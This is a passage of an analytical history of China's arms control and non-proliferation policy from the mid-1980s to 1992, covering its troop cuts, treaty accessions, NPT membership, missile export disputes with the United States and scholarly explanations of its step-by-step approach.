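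The cuts also had a political purpose, according to the CIA's *China: Forging Ahead With Military Reform* (1986). It argues that Deng's main aim in reforming the army was to get soldiers out of general policymaking, where many older officers distrusted his economic programme. He had criticised the army as bloated and undisciplined as early as 1975, and its poor performance against Vietnam in 1979 had made its privileges harder to defend. At least half of those leaving were to be officers, so Deng could retire the old commanders and promote younger professionals. In September 1985 ten members resigned from the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, and seven of them were senior soldier-politicians.

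The analysts' ranking of Deng's motives is a judgement, and Deng had reasons to stress savings in public. But each of the three domestic aims they identified (making the army less political, more professional and cheaper) would have justified large cuts even if China had gained nothing diplomatically.

The reduction was real, though its size is less certain than the round number suggests. China's State Council Information Office later gave these figures:

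- the armed forces fell from 4.238 million in the mid-1980s to 3.235 million by 1987 and 3.199 million by 1990, a total cut of 24.5 per cent;
- they retired about 10,000 artillery pieces, 1,100 tanks, 2,500 aircraft and 610 naval vessels;
- they closed, merged or downgraded more than 5,900 units above regimental level.

In the same reform, the army reclassified most of its officers in research, engineering, education, the arts and health as civilian staff. If they no longer counted as military personnel, some of the million people counted as cut from the army stayed in their jobs. The office did not say how many. No foreign inspectors checked the numbers, and China made no agreement preventing it from enlarging the army again.

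Still, the troop cut removed more Chinese military equipment than any treaty China joined in these years. Deng admitted that it would also leave several hundred thousand demobilised officers needing work. China accepted this burden for its own reasons, and no other country had to offer anything in return.

### How China used them

China almost at once began presenting the troop cut, a decision about the size and quality of its army, as a contribution to international disarmament negotiations. Three weeks after Deng's speech, its ambassador in Geneva sent extracts from it, along with a speech by Hu, to the president of the Conference on Disarmament. The United Nations' *Letter dated 85/06/25 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament* (1985) lists them as a three-page conference document.

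The troop cut and the test pledge helped China answer the criticism that it had for years called on others to disarm while building up its own nuclear forces. In his March 1986 speech, Zhao said that disarmament came "through deeds, not words". He mentioned China's reductions in troops and spending and made the test pledge before setting out what the United States and the Soviet Union should do, which made his demands sound fairer. But neither measure reduced the number of Chinese nuclear weapons, which other countries would eventually want China to limit.

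The pledge also got favourable coverage abroad. *Recent Months in Review* (Bacher 1986), a news column in a Canadian peace magazine, reported it under the heading "Chinese End Atmospheric Tests", alongside a fall in the military's share of the Chinese budget. A reader who did not know the dates might have thought China was stopping a programme still under way.

That autumn China put forward two draft resolutions in the General Assembly, one on nuclear disarmament and one on conventional weapons. Both said that the United States and the Soviet Union had special responsibilities. China presented them in the First Committee for five years, and according to the State Council Information Office they passed by consensus. China had earlier announced that it would not take part in votes, and the CIA had predicted in 1982 that it would mostly support other countries' proposals, but on this subject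 it was now leading.

The resolutions were not binding, and they were mainly about what other countries should do. The two superpowers could accept them fairly easily because they had already agreed in 1978 that the largest nuclear powers bore a special responsibility. The State Council Information Office credits the resolutions with an important role in the disarmament of the late 1980s. This seems doubtful, because Washington and Moscow reached their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles through their own bargaining, which had started long before China's first draft.

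China also hosted a UN disarmament symposium in Beijing in March 1987, where Qian Qichen, the vice foreign minister, repeated that China would never take part in the arms race. Hosting a meeting was easy, but it marked a change for a government that had refused in 1972 even to sit on the preparatory committee for a disarmament conference.

### Counting signatures

Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston, two American scholars of Chinese security policy, estimated in *China and Arms Control Institutions* (1999) how many of the arms control agreements China was eligible to sign it had actually signed. They put the share at 10 to 20 per cent in 1970 and 85 to 90 per cent in 1996.

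A short list of major agreements gives a similar result:

| End of year | Open to China | Joined or signed | Share | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5 | 1 | 20% | Partial Test Ban Treaty, NPT, Outer Space Treaty, Latin American protocol |
| 1991 | 12 | 9 | 75% | Partial Test Ban Treaty, NPT, convention on environmental warfare |
| 1996 | 15 | 13 | 87% | Partial Test Ban Treaty, convention on environmental warfare |

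The 1970 total consists of one agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on chemical and biological warfare. The 1991 total adds the seven treaties of the 1980s and the Latin American protocol. The 1996 total also includes the NPT, the chemical weapons convention, the comprehensive test ban and the protocols to an African nuclear-free zone. A different list of agreements would change the percentages somewhat but is unlikely to change the direction of the trend.

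The percentage is a flawed measure of commitment because it counts the Seabed Treaty the same as the NPT. The 1991 row shows that China had joined three quarters of the agreements, but it had still not joined the two best-known treaties on nuclear weapons or accepted a treaty limit on the number or quality of its nuclear weapons.

Signing a treaty also does not by itself bind a country to it. By the end of 1996, China had signed but not ratified three of the thirteen agreements in the last row: the chemical weapons convention, the test ban and the African protocols. It ratified the convention and the protocols the next year but has never ratified the test ban. A count of agreements also cannot show whether a government obeys them, or whether it would have behaved differently without them. It does show that China had stopped rejecting arms control treaties as a category, which was a change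 from 1971.

### Whether it was free

Of the seven treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest to describe as requiring no sacrifice from China, because it bans an entire class of weapons. The American government has reported since the 1990s that China had an offensive biological weapons programme before it joined the convention in 1984 and probably kept part of it afterwards. China denies this, and little of the American evidence is public.

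If China had no biological weapons programme, joining the Biological Weapons Convention meant giving up only the option of starting one. Otherwise, it had to close its programme or break the treaty. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happened, because the convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but China could veto an investigation of itself. The Soviet Union had helped to write the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, as Russia acknowledged in 1992. China would have known that cheating was possible, even if it never meant to cheat.

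When China joined the Biological Weapons Convention, it criticised the treaty for lacking effective verification and for not explicitly banning use. It had made a similar complaint about verification when it signed the convention on conventional weapons. These criticisms made the treaties look weak without making China look reluctant. Other governments could also quote them when China later argued for limits on chemical weapons inspections.

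The State Council Information Office says that China has sent the United Nations information under the biological convention every year since 1987, as the parties had agreed. In 1995 China promised to take an active part in talks on strengthening verification. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, so China never had to decide whether to admit inspectors.

The rules on mines became stricter in 1996, when the parties to the convention on conventional weapons amended its protocol on mines to require, among other things, that metal detectors be able to find anti-personnel mines. China ratified the amendment in 1998. It used a clause that let it delay the more expensive changes for up to nine years, but it had to replace or destroy older mines. When China signed the convention in 1981, it could not have known that these stricter rules would follow. It could have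 refused the amendment, though by then it had been a party to the convention for sixteen years and had helped negotiate the text.

A promise that requires no sacrifice at first can also become a constraint as technology changes. When China joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1983, it had no plan to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2021 it tested a glider that a rocket carried most of the way around the world before releasing it. Lawyers disagree about whether such a system would violate the treaty if it carried a nuclear warhead, since it might not complete an orbit.

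The seven treaties also weakened some of China's arguments for staying out of the NPT. After joining the Seabed Treaty in February 1991, China could not consistently reject another treaty on the grounds that the superpowers had drafted it. It still objected to the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, though it had now accepted a similar division in the South Pacific as well as in Latin America.

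## Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting missile export guidelines, 1991–1992

By the late 1980s, some Chinese officials had noticed the inconsistency in refusing to join the NPT while assuring other governments that China already behaved much as the treaty required. China joined in March 1992. Around the same time, it promised the United States that it would respect limits on missile exports. That promise was harder to keep because Chinese firms were making money from missiles.

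### The debate before the decision

Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials and experts in 2000 and 2001, dates the start of the internal debate about joining the treaty to late 1987 or early 1988. Some officials had realised that joining would place no new practical burden on China, since its existing export pledges covered much the same ground. That left the political question of whether to give up a principle China had defended for twenty years.

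Arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were making the principle harder to defend. In 1987 the two countries had agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. By the end of 1990 they had also signed agreements on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe, and they were close to a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. China could no longer argue as easily that the NPT restricted weak countries while strong ones kept building weapons. Medeiros found that this mattered especially to the Chinese military.

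Developing countries, including Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia, were also joining the treaty. China had attacked the NPT on behalf of such countries, and continuing to do so was awkward once they chose to join.

Colonel Zou Yunhua, an arms control specialist in the Chinese army, made the case for the treaty in a Beijing journal in spring 1990. She wrote that it had defects but had slowed the countries closest to a bomb and reduced their number. She also worried that weapon designs and manufacturing know-how were leaking onto the world market. Other Chinese writers thought the treaty might keep Japan or Taiwan from building nuclear weapons. Taiwan had been working towards one until the United States made it stop in 1988.

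China's nuclear industry had a commercial interest in joining the NPT. It still hoped to buy American reactors, and membership would remove one obstacle to putting the 1985 cooperation agreement with the United States into effect.

In August 1990 China sent diplomats to observe the NPT's five-yearly review conference, which Medeiros takes as a sign that a decision was near. He treats these motives as the underlying ones and China's isolation after June 1989 as the immediate one. The two kinds of motive are hard to separate because the debate began before the killings around Tiananmen Square, but Zou's article and the observer mission came afterwards, when China had new reasons to look cooperative.

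### Tiananmen, Japan and France

In June 1989 the United States stopped arms sales to China, military exchanges and most high-level contacts, and asked international lenders to postpone new loans. Japan suspended much of its aid. Talks between Washington and Beijing on missile exports also stopped.

At first this made Chinese restraint less likely. In 1988 China had moderated its missile sales partly to protect its military co-operation with the United States, and that co-operation was now gone. By late 1989 American officials feared that China would drop the promises it had made.

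Over the next two years, isolation instead pushed China toward arms control. Some in the Communist Party argued that the West, having broken up the Soviet bloc, would turn on China next, and that China should lead a united front against it. But Deng Xiaoping wanted to repair relations with the main powers because his economic reforms needed their capital and technology. Arms control suited this purpose because foreign governments wanted it and, unlike concessions on human rights, it did not threaten the party's control at home.

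In June 1991 France announced, without telling Beijing in advance, that it would join the NPT. This would leave China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. Later that month Chinese officials told Reginald Bartholomew, the State Department's senior arms control official, that they were "seriously considering" joining.

China saved the public announcement for a visit by the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, who could offer something in return. Premier Li Peng made the announcement on 10 August. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China since Tiananmen. He had wanted progress on arms sales and proliferation, and Japan supplied about 70 per cent of China's development aid. During the visit he offered emergency flood relief, and the two sides discussed about $6 billion for economic and farming projects. Li declared that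 relations were back to normal.

Medeiros thinks France's decision affected only when China joined, because the debate had been running for more than three years and was already heading towards membership. According to him, the conventional view is that the decision settled whether China would join.

The timing partly supports the conventional view, since years of discussion had produced no decision until China announced one about ten weeks after France. Medeiros also relies on interviews with Chinese officials, who would prefer not to say that China had followed France. On the other hand, China could hardly have reversed a twenty-year policy in ten weeks without earlier preparation. China also joined first, on 9 March 1992, and France joined on 3 August, as the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) records. France's influence probably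 went beyond timing, because China could have put the decision off indefinitely if France's announcement had not forced it to decide that year.

### What the treaty required of China

Most of the NPT's obligations fall on the non-nuclear states. The table sets out what the main articles meant for China.

| Article | What it provides | Effect on China in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to make or acquire them | Its 1984 pledge became a legal duty |
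| II and III.1 | Non-nuclear states give up the weapons and accept safeguards | None |
| III.2 | Nuclear material and specialised equipment may go to non-nuclear states only under safeguards | Its pledge to require safeguards on its exports became a legal duty |
| VI | Every party must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | A duty to negotiate, with no numbers or dates |
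| VIII | Amendments need the consent of every nuclear power in the treaty | A veto over changes to the text |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a device before 1967 | Legal recognition of its status |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | A way out, though it would have to give its reasons |

The treaty bound China from the day it joined. The entry for France in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993) illustrates this by giving the same date for the deposit of the papers and their legal effect.

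Article I mattered most for China because of Pakistan. In it, nuclear powers promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to get the bomb, as quoted in *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a guide by the American non-profit NTI. The promise covered Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty but counted as a non-nuclear state because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In 1985 China had refused to sign an American summary of China's promises that reportedly mentioned Pakistan, but it now had a legal duty that covered Pakistan without naming it.

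The treaty does not define "assist", and nobody inspects nuclear powers to check whether they comply with Article I. Article III.2 covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material but does not list that equipment. The Zangger Committee, a group of supplier states, keeps such a list, but China did not join the committee until October 1997, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

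This looseness led to a dispute in 1996, when American newspapers reported that a Chinese company had sold ring magnets to Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, which was closed to inspectors. The magnets go into the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Only months earlier, the State Council Information Office had claimed that China had strictly fulfilled its NPT obligations since 1992. China at first denied the sale. In May it promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards, and American officials said they had private assurances that this covered ring magnets. Medeiros thinks Chinese officials learned from the affair that their unpublished internal rules could not control the industry.

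Article III.2 leaves another gap because it requires safeguards only on the nuclear material involved in a sale, not on the buyer's other nuclear material. At the end of 1991 China agreed to build Pakistan a power reactor. The treaty allowed the deal as long as inspectors could visit that reactor, whatever Pakistan was doing elsewhere.

Joining the NPT even strengthened China's position in one dispute with the United States, which wanted it to end all nuclear trade with Iran. Iran was an NPT member that accepted inspections, and the treaty affirms the right of such countries to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1992 China agreed to sell Iran a 20-megawatt research reactor, but it cancelled the sale the same year under American pressure that went beyond the treaty's requirements.

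The claim that China would give up nothing by joining the treaty was true only if it was already keeping its export pledges. If it was still helping Pakistan's weapons programme, it had a good deal to give up. In September 1991 the government also said it would notify the IAEA of nuclear material it traded with non-nuclear states in amounts above the equivalent of one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. In February 1993 it extended this to all nuclear material and to exports of nuclear equipment.

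As far as China knew when it joined the treaty in 1992, these duties might last only a few years. Article X required the parties to meet in 1995, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide how long to extend it. Joining gave China a vote in that decision. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and China did not object.

### A treaty without a ceiling

On 21 May 1992, ten weeks after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China carried out its largest underground nuclear test in Xinjiang. Estimates of its yield range from about 660 kilotons to more than a megaton. Even the lower figure is over four times the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted for their underground tests.

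The test did not break any of China's commitments. The NPT does not forbid nuclear powers from testing, building or improving their weapons, and China's 1986 promise covered only atmospheric tests. France had suspended its tests that April, and Russia was not testing either. China kept testing until July 1996, shortly before it signed the test ban treaty.

Article VI, the only part of the NPT that bears on the size of China's arsenal, applies to every party. China had always said that the two largest powers must disarm first, but the article has no provision for any party to wait. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the article obliges states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The opinion is not binding, and no nuclear power has changed its forces because of it.

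More than thirty years later, the treaty still sets no limit on the size of China's nuclear forces. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' conduct on nuclear disarmament, lists China as a party to the NPT and reports that it continued to expand those forces dramatically in 2023.

### Missiles for sale

China had built some of its missiles specifically to sell, which set them apart from its nuclear exports. In the 1980s the government cut its military orders and told the defence industry to find its own income. The aerospace firms were good at making ballistic missiles and could not easily make much else. In 1984 one of their institutes began developing the M-9, which had a range of 600 kilometres, purely for export. The shorter-range M-11 followed in 1985.

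In April 1987 the United States and six allies published the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its members agree to a strong presumption against selling any missile that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. They also restrict sales of missile components. The MTCR is not a treaty, and China had no part in writing it.

The following March, American officials discovered that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about thirty DF-3 missiles, which had a range of 2,650 kilometres. An army-owned company had arranged the sale, reportedly for close to $3 billion. The sale disposed of missiles the army was retiring, and China hoped it would also persuade the Saudis to end diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which they did in 1990.

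In September 1988 the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited Beijing, where Deng privately promised him that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. In exchange the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, which would earn China $15 million to $30 million a launch. Carlucci said he was fully satisfied, but he had not established what China meant by "intermediate-range". Syria had already paid a deposit for the M-9, and Pakistan was negotiating for the M-11. Nobody in Washington could be sure that the promise covered either missile.

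Chinese leaders thought the American position was hypocritical, because the United States sold far more weapons than China did, including strike aircraft that could deliver a bomb more accurately than a missile. President Yang Shangkun made this complaint to an American magazine in 1991, using the saying about magistrates and lamps that the *People's Daily* had used against the NPT in 1968. The complaint was partly fair, since aircraft can also carry nuclear weapons, and the MTCR restricted the missiles China sold best without restricting the aircraft that were its critics' strongest export. But ballistic missiles arrived within minutes and were very hard to shoot down, so a country had good reason to find a neighbour's missiles more alarming than its aircraft.

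### The promise to Baker

The Bush administration reopened the subject in December 1989, when Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department went secretly to Beijing. Chinese officials told them privately that China would respect the MTCR's limits, but said publicly only that it had no plans to sell medium-range missiles to the Middle East. President Bush then allowed three satellites to go to China for launch. In mid-1990 American intelligence detected the delivery of a training M-11 and a launcher to Pakistan.

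On 27 May 1991, Bush announced sanctions that barred two Chinese companies from buying American missile-related goods for two years. Washington also blocked sales of fast computers and new satellite exports to China. Two days later, Bush renewed China's normal trade status, which many in Congress wanted to make conditional on China's conduct. The sanctions put pressure on Beijing and also showed those members that he was acting on proliferation.

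On a visit in June, Bartholomew offered to drop the sanctions if China committed to the MTCR. China refused to make this commitment, which would have restricted many of its sales. During the same visit, its officials told him they were considering joining the NPT, which would restrict few of them. The sanctions took effect on 25 June.

Secretary of State James Baker came to Beijing in November, on the first public visit by a senior American official since Tiananmen. Both sides badly needed a result. Li Peng would not commit to the missile export guidelines. Baker and the foreign minister, Qian Qichen, reached an agreement in the last hours of the trip, but they came away with different versions of it.

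- **Baker's version.** China intended to adhere to the MTCR's guidelines and parameters, and this applied to both the M-9 and the M-11.
- **The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version.** China "may consider observing" the guidelines and parameters in actual transfers.

The Americans wanted their version in writing. Bush asked Li for a letter when they met at the United Nations in January 1992, and China sent one in February. Its contents are secret. Washington soon lifted the sanctions, and China then publicly confirmed Baker's description. Baker told Congress that the commitment specifically covered both missiles.

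His later accounts were more modest. In his memoirs he recalled that the Chinese had objected to "will observe" and insisted on "intends to observe", which he took as a hint that someone in China's defence industry might cheat. In a 1998 interview with Medeiros he said the promise clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11.

China and the United States disagreed over whether the M-11 fell under the MTCR's threshold, a range of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. China said the missile was exempt because its advertised range was 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload. The United States held that it was covered because missiles fly further with lighter loads, and the M-11 would exceed 300 kilometres carrying 500 kilograms.

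Even so, the promise affected China's exports. China cancelled its M-9 contract with Syria, giving up a lawful sale for which it had already taken money, and for most of 1992 it did not act on its M-11 contract with Pakistan. American sanctions clearly helped to obtain the promise, because China refused to make it in June and then made it in November in exchange for their removal. Medeiros gives at least as much weight to politics in Beijing, where Deng and Qian needed to show that compromise with Washington brought results.

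### The five-power talks and the F-16s

China also took part in talks on conventional arms. After the 1991 Gulf War, Bush proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council, which had supplied most of the Middle East's weapons, agree to restrain their sales there. The five met in Paris in July 1991, in London that October, and in Washington in February and May 1992. In London they adopted guidelines for avoiding sales likely to increase tension or prolong a conflict. Each government would judge its own sales, so the guidelines did not prohibit any particular sale.

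The Chinese delegation, led by officers of the army's General Staff, then would not accept that ballistic missiles should be classed with weapons of mass destruction. It argued that missiles and combat aircraft were equally potent, and that a seller should have to notify the others before a missile sale but remain free to make it.

On 2 September 1992 Bush announced that the United States would sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, worth about $5.8 billion. He was running for re-election, trailing Bill Clinton by more than 20 points, and he spoke at the factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the order would save some 6,000 jobs. His officials pointed out that China had just agreed to buy 24 advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia. But the sale was hard to reconcile with the United States' promise in August 1982 that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity and would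 gradually decline.

China stopped attending the five-power talks, which never resumed. A former CIA official later testified that China had delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan that November. Beijing denied this, and the State Department decided that the evidence proved only a transfer of components.

Medeiros thinks China probably shipped the missiles in retaliation for the F-16s. The timing fits, and Chinese negotiators soon began to argue openly that American arms sales to Taiwan were a form of proliferation. Some also reasoned that if Washington could interpret its 1982 promise loosely, China could do the same with the MTCR. But the contract with Pakistan was older than the F-16 sale, and China had other reasons to arm Pakistan against India. The F-16 sale may only have removed a reason to delay the shipment.

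China's withdrawal from the five-power talks has a clearer cause, although China gave up little by leaving. It disliked where the talks were heading and had opposed the strictest proposals, and the F-16 sale gave it a respectable reason to leave. The other four powers were also still selling arms. Within days of the F-16 announcement, Bush announced the sale of 72 F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia.

The withdrawal failed to change American policy, since Taiwan got its aircraft. But it let China protest without breaking an agreement, and it showed Washington that it could not count on China to attend. This had some value later. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions over the M-11, and China threatened to reconsider its MTCR promise and refused further talks. Washington made two concessions just to restart the talks, approving the sale of a supercomputer and exempting commercial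 satellites from the sanctions, and China returned in January 1994.

The United States eventually got a better promise in October 1994, when China agreed not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. This settled the dispute about the M-11 on American terms. China agreed only after Clinton had stopped making its trade status depend on human rights.

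China never suspended its NPT membership or threatened to leave the treaty over the F-16s, though the sale angered it more than anything the United States had done on nuclear matters. This was probably because leaving would have been a poor way to put pressure on Washington. China would have had to explain to the Security Council how a sale of conventional fighters to Taiwan justified leaving a nuclear treaty, and it would have offended more than 150 other parties, many of them developing countries whose support it wanted. Walking out of the five-power talks, by contrast, required no notice and affected only four other governments.

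## Why China moved step by step

By the end of 1992, China had left the five-power talks on arms sales, was probably interpreting its missile promise loosely, and remained in the NPT. Scholars explain its path in four main ways: China joined when joining required little sacrifice, taking part changed its officials' minds, the United States pushed it, or it disliked being isolated. These explanations overlap, and each fits some steps much better than others.

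### The steps compared

The table applies the four questions to each step.

| Step | Limits China's own weapons? | Opens Chinese facilities? | Limits Chinese exports? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN seat and First Committee, 1971 | No | No | No | None needed; China could sit out votes |
| Latin American protocol, 1973–74 | Not their number; only their use and placement in the region | No | Only nuclear weapons, which it was not selling | Three months' notice |
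| Geneva disarmament body, 1980 | No | No | No | An empty chair |
| Seven treaties, 1981–91 | Mostly kinds it did not have or plan; biological weapons disputed | Antarctic stations only | Very little | Usually three months' to a year's notice |
| Nuclear export pledges, 1983–85 | No | No | Yes: no sales without safeguards | No formal procedure |
| IAEA membership, 1984 | No | No | No | Written notice |
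| Troop cut, 1985–87 | Yes, conventional forces | No | No | China could recruit again |
| Pledge on atmospheric tests, 1986 | Yes, but it had stopped these tests in 1980 | No | No | None stated |
| Safeguards agreement, 1988 | No | Yes, plants that China lists | No | Six months' notice |
| Missile promise, 1991–92 | No | No | Yes: the M-9, and arguably the M-11 | None stated |
| NPT, 1992 | No | No | Yes, though earlier pledges covered much the same ground | Three months' notice, with reasons |

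Only the nuclear export pledges, the missile promise and the troop cut required China to give up much. China made the export pledges and the missile promise while bargaining with the United States, and it wanted the troop cut anyway. It made all three commitments outside treaties, in forms it could more easily drop or reinterpret, and joined treaties only when they required it to give up little.

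### Joining where it was cheap

The simplest explanation is that China's aims stayed the same and it joined an agreement once joining became useful or required it to give up little. Political scientists call this adaptation. If this explanation is right, China should have accepted agreements that required it to give up nothing, resisted anything that affected its nuclear forces, and changed its position when what it had to give up changed.

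Much of the table fits this explanation. China renounced atmospheric tests more than five years after its last one. In June 1991 it was ready to consider the NPT but not the missile guidelines, which would have restricted far more of its sales. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) notes that the treaties on outer space, the seabed, Antarctica and nuclear-free zones placed no real limit on China's arsenal or on how China deployed it. It adds that China consistently refused to join negotiations that would have reduced its nuclear forces.

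Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, traces the aims behind this pattern to a tradition of arms control that China developed as the weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship. Many scholars instead treat the theory that came out of American–Soviet dealings as universal. In Wu's account, China protects the modernisation of its forces, puts building military capabilities ahead of reassuring rivals and reducing risks, and keeps a great deal secret. Chinese policy on nuclear testing fits this description well, since China offered to discuss a ban while its scientists hurried to finish a smaller warhead.

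Wu also relates this tradition to nuclear learning, in which a government's ideas about nuclear weapons change with experience, and thinks the tradition faces new challenges as China's nuclear capabilities grow. A policy designed for a weak nuclear power may not suit a strong one, so China could change its approach to arms control again even if its goals stay the same.

Adaptation explains China's approach to the NPT least well. In 1971 the treaty would have required China to give up almost nothing, yet China stayed out for two decades. The treaty would have prohibited its help to Pakistan and its nuclear sales without safeguards, which explains part of the delay. But China had little such help or trade to give up in the first few years, and its help to Pakistan had not clearly ended when it joined.

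Joining a treaty it had called a fraud would surely have embarrassed the Chinese government, and that was a drawback too. But anyone who counts embarrassment as a drawback needs a way to measure it apart from China's refusal to join. Otherwise, every refusal will count as proof that the drawbacks were too great. The same problem arises with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which China did not sign even after 1986, although it had promised most of what the treaty required.

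### Whether officials changed their minds

In his 1996 article *Learning versus Adaptation*, Alastair Iain Johnston drew the standard distinction between adapting and learning. A government adapts when it changes its methods to suit new circumstances but keeps its goals and its view of how the world works. It learns when it changes those goals or that view. Either could explain why China joined the NPT. Its officials were adapting if they wanted Japanese loans but still believed that only Chinese strength kept China safe, and had learned if they had come to believe that a rule binding everyone made China safer.

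Johnston concluded that adaptation explained most of China's arms control policy in the 1980s and early 1990s. In his later book *Social States* (2008), which covers 1980 to 2000, he gave more weight to socialisation, the ways in which membership of a group changes how a state behaves. He described three of them:

- **Mimicking.** Newcomers copy the other members because they are unsure how to behave.
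- **Social influence.** They seek approval and avoid disapproval without changing their beliefs.
- **Persuasion.** They come to believe something new.

Johnston found mimicking mainly in China's early work in Geneva, social influence in its 1996 decision on the test ban, and persuasion mainly in Asian security talks that began in 1994. Only persuasion counts as learning as his earlier article defines it, so even his book offers little evidence that China learned in this sense before 1992.

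Others see more influence from foreign specialists. Garrett and Glaser (1995), in *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control*, cite China's decision to join the NPT as evidence that discussions between Chinese and American specialists had affected Chinese thinking. Medeiros reports that the American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments about the dangers of proliferation apparently helped persuade the Beijing institute that designs China's nuclear warheads to support the treaty. This is suggestive, but it does not show that the institute persuaded the leadership.

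If taking part changes minds, China should have come to accept the rules of bodies it belonged to more fully than the rules of bodies it did not. The contrast between nuclear and missile exports fits this. From 1984 the heads of China's nuclear industry went to the IAEA's General Conference every year, where they learned what other suppliers expected. China did not belong to the group of governments behind the missile guidelines. Medeiros finds that Chinese officials gradually accepted a general rule against spreading nuclear weapons, but that few accepted one against selling missiles. Other differences may also explain the contrast, since missiles earned more money and had become linked to American arms sales to Taiwan.

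Learning explains China's position on its own arsenal least well. By 1992, its diplomats had spent twelve years in Geneva hearing proposals for freezes, cuts and test bans. They still insisted that the superpowers go first, and had made that condition vaguer once the superpowers came closer to meeting it.

Learning can also make a government less cooperative. In the 1990s, scientists from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, explained to Chinese colleagues how defences against shorter-range missiles might undermine the treaty limiting American and Russian missile defences. Chinese nuclear and aerospace scientists then pressed the Foreign Ministry to take up the issue. China became a well-informed opponent of American missile defence, and by the end of the decade the issue had led it to lose interest in some other arms control proposals.

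### How China acquired its experts

China had almost no arms control specialists when it took its seat in Geneva in 1980. Medeiros concludes that it acquired them mainly in response to outside demands. Delegates needed instructions, so ministries had to find people who could write them.

The Foreign Ministry moved first, setting up a disarmament division in 1982. Its staff of about five knew international organisations but not arms control. Small groups in Geneva and New York followed the debates and sent working papers home. In 1983 the ministry created the post of disarmament ambassador and gave it to Qian Jiadong, a former secretary to Zhou Enlai. Qian had no background in the subject, but the political and military leaders trusted him. The division trained several junior officials, including Sha Zukang, who ran Chinese arms control diplomacy in the 1990s.

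The diplomats soon needed technical help. In 1983 the defence industry's information centre, which studied foreign weapons, formed a working group of three to five people and began sending staff to Geneva in rotation. The army had started sending intelligence officers there around 1982, first to learn the subject and then to report to senior commanders. Pan Zhenqiang, a military academic, spent 1982 with the Geneva delegation and also spent a year at Stanford University in the early 1980s. He then started arms control research at the army's National Defence University.

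These people worked in separate organisations and rarely met. Many diplomats first worked on arms control alongside a soldier or a defence engineer in a Geneva delegation. President Reagan's missile defence plan gave them a reason to meet in China. In October 1986 more than 50 specialists gathered at the seaside resort of Beidaihe for China's first large arms control conference, but nobody from the nuclear weapons or aerospace institutes presented a paper.

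The weapons scientists joined in towards the end of the 1980s, and foreigners did much to bring this about. In 1988 the US National Academy of Sciences began regular meetings with Chinese scientists. Eight Chinese experts attended the first meeting and 28 attended the third, in 1992. Also in 1988, the warhead design institute and a foreign affairs institute held an arms control conference in Beijing with the Rome-based International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, had helped the warhead designers apply for the American foundation grant that partly paid for it. Attendance at the conference grew from 58 Chinese and 8 foreigners in 1988 to 85 Chinese and 24 foreigners in 1992.

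Five aerospace scientists formed a group that met by the sea for ten days each year to discuss papers. They also advised the Foreign Ministry without pay. In the early 1990s another group started at the academy that built China's surface-to-surface missiles. Its members told Medeiros that the American sanctions of 1991 had encouraged them to study the missile guidelines. By then the defence industry commission had also formed a panel of ten to twenty leading experts from different organisations. The panel met every month or two.

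At first, China joined arms control institutions before it had the relevant experts. It entered the Geneva body two years before it had a disarmament division, and it joined the IAEA when nobody in the division specialised in nuclear proliferation. The leadership must have taken both decisions for reasons other than advice from such experts.

By the time of the NPT decision, China's arms control specialists could influence policy in turn. When the internal debate began in 1987 or 1988, China had diplomats with years of experience in Geneva and officers who closely followed the American–Soviet talks. Medeiros credits officials in this growing community with noticing that China was rejecting a treaty whose duties it had largely accepted. Without specialists, the government might have kept repeating its slogans from 1968.

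Still, the experts worked for the Foreign Ministry, the army and the weapons industry, and could only advise. Their debate about the NPT produced no decision until France announced it would join. The experts could also advise against restraint, as the weapons scientists did in 1986 when they asked for faster testing.

The number of arms control staff grew fastest after 1992. In 1997 the Foreign Ministry replaced its disarmament division, which by then had about 15 people, with a full department of about 40, while the government was cutting staff. China had by then joined the NPT, the chemical weapons convention and the test ban treaty, and needed people to handle the obligations.

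### American pressure and rewards

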